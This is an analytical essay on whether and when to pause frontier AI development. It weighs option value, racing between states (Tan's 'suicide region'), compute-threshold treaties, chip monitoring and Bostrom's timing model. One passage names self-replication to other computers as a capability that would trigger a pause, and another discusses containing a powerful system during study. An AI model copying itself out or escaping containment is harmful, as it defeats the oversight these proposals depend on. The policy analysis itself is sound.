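Irving proposes mathematical theory and scaled-down experiments that imitate the problem of supervising something smarter than oneself. Neither needs stronger models. A theoretical result might show that one family of training methods fails where another succeeds, so that companies know which to abandon. If so, people can learn something important by waiting. But AI companies have made most of their progress by trial and error, and nobody yet knows how well theory will predict the behaviour of superintelligence. Belrose's worry also applies to the scaled-down experiments, since their results have to carry over to much larger systems.

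### Answers that come too late

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October 2026 essay for TIME, Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The figure, which he did not present as precise, reflects fundamental disagreements about AI that he does not expect anyone to resolve "until it's too late to change course". He concluded that people must act despite the uncertainty and that the time to pause is now.

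If Irving is right that the answers will come too late, the argument for pausing to find them is much weaker. His case for a pause rests instead on expected value. At even odds of disaster, building is worth 50 − 150 = −100, which is enough to rule it out. He also said in the interview that he wanted time to work out more of the safety case.

His claim is at least as strong an objection to the main alternative, which is to keep building and stop if evidence of danger emerges. That plan depends on the option to stop, which has no value if the evidence arrives after the point of no return.

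How much a pause would help depends on why the answers would be late. If only superintelligence can reveal how superintelligence behaves, no pause is long enough. But the answers may be late because AI is advancing faster than the science, in which case slowing AI down gives the science time to catch up. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, gives climate change as an example of how slowly scientists can reach agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a consensus emerged. She attributes such delays to strict norms about what counts as evidence, which also make science reliable. A ban that ends only when scientists agree could therefore continue long after the best-informed people knew enough to decide.

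How long the developer should be willing to wait for an answer depends on how much of the project's value each year of delay destroys. In the worked example, if a period is a year and the full truth is certain to emerge eventually, she should be willing to wait up to 27 years for it. If delay destroys only 1% of the value each year, the limit rises to about 137 years, provided that nobody else builds the system first.

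## Rivals, the power to stop, and the cost of delay

A rival may well build the system first, and may take less care. Suppose the rival's system has a 30% chance of disaster and the developer's own has a 20% chance, with the same gains and losses whoever builds. The rival's system is then worth 70 − 90 = −20. Waiting is worth 76 if the choice stays open and, without discounting the loss, −20 if the rival builds first. Waiting is therefore better than building now only if the chance that the choice stays open is above about 42%.

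With no rival, the developer could justify waiting up to 27 years for a certain answer. If a rival has a 20% chance of building each year, that limit falls to three years.

Both results assume that building first stops the rival. If the rival would build its system anyway, a developer who hurries adds her own risk to the rival's without preventing it.

### Why racing states don't wait

In standard investment theory, a larger possible loss is a reason to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how a race can remove that reason. In his model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The state that deploys first pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability *π*. If the system is unsafe, both states lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, their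 expected payoffs are:

- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. Holding back does not protect a state, because it still suffers the catastrophe if its rival fails and gets no share of the prize if its rival succeeds.

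The worked example's figures, with an invented deployment cost of 8, show how far this lowers the bar.

| Who decides | Deploys if | Smallest prize that justifies deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A state whose rival will deploy if it does not | *πV* > *I* | 10 |
| A state with no rival | *πV* > *I* + (1 − *π*)*D* | 85 |
| A planner acting for both states | *πV* > *I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D* | 160 |

Tan calls the range between 10 and 85 the "suicide region" because a state within it deploys despite expecting a loss. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the lower bound would stay at 10 but the upper bound would rise to 760. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back.

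In Tan's model, a "warning shot" (a limited AI disaster) has no effect on the race if it only raises governments' estimate of *D*, though many people hope it would frighten them into cooperating. It can speed the race up when each state thinks its own system is safer. A state that puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70% gains an extra 0.1 × 300 = 30 by going first, so it would deploy even a system with no other value. Tan thinks a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

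The cancellation depends on each state expecting the other to deploy if it holds back. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the smallest prize that justifies deployment rises from 10 to 47.5, and it rises further as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan contrasts his model with an earlier one from the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint is stable when the feared loss exceeds the advantage of going first. The RAND model describes states deciding whether to race, while Tan's describes a race already under way. Which model fits today depends on what Washington and Beijing believe about each other, which cannot be derived from Tan's algebra. Tan also compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting for information to later work.

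A penalty that only the leader pays does not cancel out. Tan calculates that it would have to be at least 2*D*, or 600 in the example, to make the leader as cautious as the planner. Nobody could collect the penalty after an extinction, so he wants developers to post the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. In his formula, the leader pays the penalty only when the system proves unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 120 would be enough in the example.

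Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and he treats the result as a direction for policy. It is also unclear who could collect from two rival powers. Amodei favours regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is not enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up". Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, promising the follower about 47% of it would have the same effect as the penalty of 600.

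### Building later or pausing later

A pause today keeps open the option to build later. Many opponents of an immediate pause would rather keep the option to pause later if the danger becomes clear.

Suppose the developer builds now and has some chance of noticing a bad system early enough to lose 10 instead of 300. With no rival, she would need at least a 97% chance of noticing in time to match the 76 from waiting. If the careless rival has a 50% chance of building during the wait, waiting is worth only 28, and she would need only a 14% chance. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about when to pause, because they expect different things from rivals or different amounts of warning.

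Supporters of a conditional pause want developers to stop when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers and running there unaided. Development would resume only with good evidence that the danger will not materialise. Pausing at that point rather than earlier would give safety researchers stronger models to study, which matters if much of what they learn comes from building. Evidence of danger could also strengthen the political will to stop, so a later pause might last longer than an early one. Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

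Option value can also support waiting to regulate. In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a real option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise, and that hasty rules give up this flexibility. He adds that the government is not powerless in the meantime, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI.

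Rinehart and the advocates of a pause disagree about which mistake people can correct. A legislature can repeal a bad law, although the firms it drove out may not return. If people can also recover from the harm AI does, it makes sense to find out which rules they need before writing them. But several of the tools Rinehart lists, such as court cases and product recalls, are mostly used after something has gone wrong. On existential risks he writes that "detection is more important than prevention", which can be true only if detection comes early enough and somebody can act on it.

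Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that it will come early enough. Their draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

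Unpredictability alone does not justify a limit that low, because it is also a reason to doubt that danger is near. The argument also depends on the claim, made by Scher and colleagues, that overshooting would be far worse than stopping too soon. They also point out that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as any further training, which requires much more intrusive measures.

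The option to pause later also gets weaker with time. Chips spread, governments may build secret data centres, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and so escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research too, though they admit that doing so is normally a bad idea.

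### Building the ability to halt

Nobody can exercise an option to pause without the means to enforce a pause. According to the record on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Canadian members of parliament that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, but that countries should build what he called an off-switch, the capability "to have the option to do so".

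This is an option in the strict sense, because governments would pay now to be able to stop AI development later. In the example, each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of stopping a bad system in time raises the value of building now by 5.8.

Under the draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would spend much of its effort locating existing AI chips and tracking new ones. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and working up to the full agreement, since governments would not sign it today.

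In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, to buy time for alignment research and social institutions to keep up. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

They also explained that a credible pause would be difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Earlier arms control regimes took decades to build. A pause would also need agreed rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

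Even good monitoring might not prevent a race in the final stages. Tan argues that a leading state that can see its rival is years behind has time to be careful. But a state that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system of its own, so he would combine monitoring with a promise to share the benefits of winning.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart,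 and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued. The extra weeks may still make the next model safer, but they provide little evidence of what a full pause would cost a company.

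The activity a company pauses can matter more than the length of the pause. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If that rule stayed in force as AI took over more of the research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect of the six-week delay. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay full automation by about two months.

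Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the weeks of its announced delay on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and a pause among rivals who distrust one another will be much harder to verify than a delay that one company announces itself.

Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. RogerDearnaley, another commenter, defended this position with illustrative odds of about 80% that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if somebody else does. With those odds, the rival's system in the example would be worth −60, and waiting would make sense only if the chance of still having the choice later were at least 59%. But any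 company that considers itself the safest can use this reasoning to justify hurrying.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same narrow lead, because he thinks the slowdown must last many years, far longer than the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that a unilateral American pause might provide about six months. If Lifland is right, a country cannot slow down for long enough by using up its lead, and it needs a deal that stops its rivals too. PauseAI's demand for a treaty follows the same logic. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he would keep export controls on chips.

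### The cost of waiting

Even without rivals, a pause might never end. In a 2023 essay on indefinite pauses, Matthew Barnett warned that a permanent halt could be an existential catastrophe by stalling technological progress. He also argued that enforcing the halt would eventually require something like a global police state as chips and algorithms improved.

Governments could reduce the need for surveillance by also halting progress in chips and algorithms, and other technologies could still advance. But restricting research may slow the learning that would justify lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues would require, among other conditions, a years-long record of solving alignment problems before lifting their proposed ban, and they accept that this could take decades.

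A permanent pause is worth nothing in the worked example. Even so, waiting for a certain answer is better than building now if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below about 74%. If the pause produces only the test that is right 70% of the time, that limit falls to about 45%.

Bostrom measures the cost of delay in years of life, counting only people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below one in three.

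Those limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. To find the best date, Bostrom weighs the safety gained by waiting against the people who die in the meantime. He assumes an annual death rate of 2.5%. At that rate, if the chance of disaster is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance by about two percentage points. In most of his cases the best delay is no more than a few years. It is longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress. If the risk is very high and safety research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

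The 2.5% rate overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, a one-year delay needs to cut the 20% risk by only about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. The gap between the two rates narrows over longer delays, because the people now alive grow older and more likely to die.

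In Bostrom's model, the best course is often to move quickly until a system capable of general intelligence exists, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the real system. This is an almost extreme version of the case for pausing later, and it works only if people can contain the system while they study it and no rival deploys first. Yudkowsky thinks the methods have to work the first time, so for him this would be the worst moment to rely on learning.

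In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for acceleration, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic described its calculation as technically correct but "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, and regards it as one possible part of a more plausible view. The stance greatly affects the result. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best, in theory, if they reduce existential risk and future generations count.

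One version of the model separates the two benefits of waiting, making a system safer and finding out how safe it is. The developer initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, and runs a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. Passing one test lowers the average estimate of risk from 50% to about 20%, before counting the effect of the safety work itself.

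In this version, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing improves the expected outcome by only a small percentage, partly, Bostrom says, because he assumed the tests were infrequent and insensitive. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.
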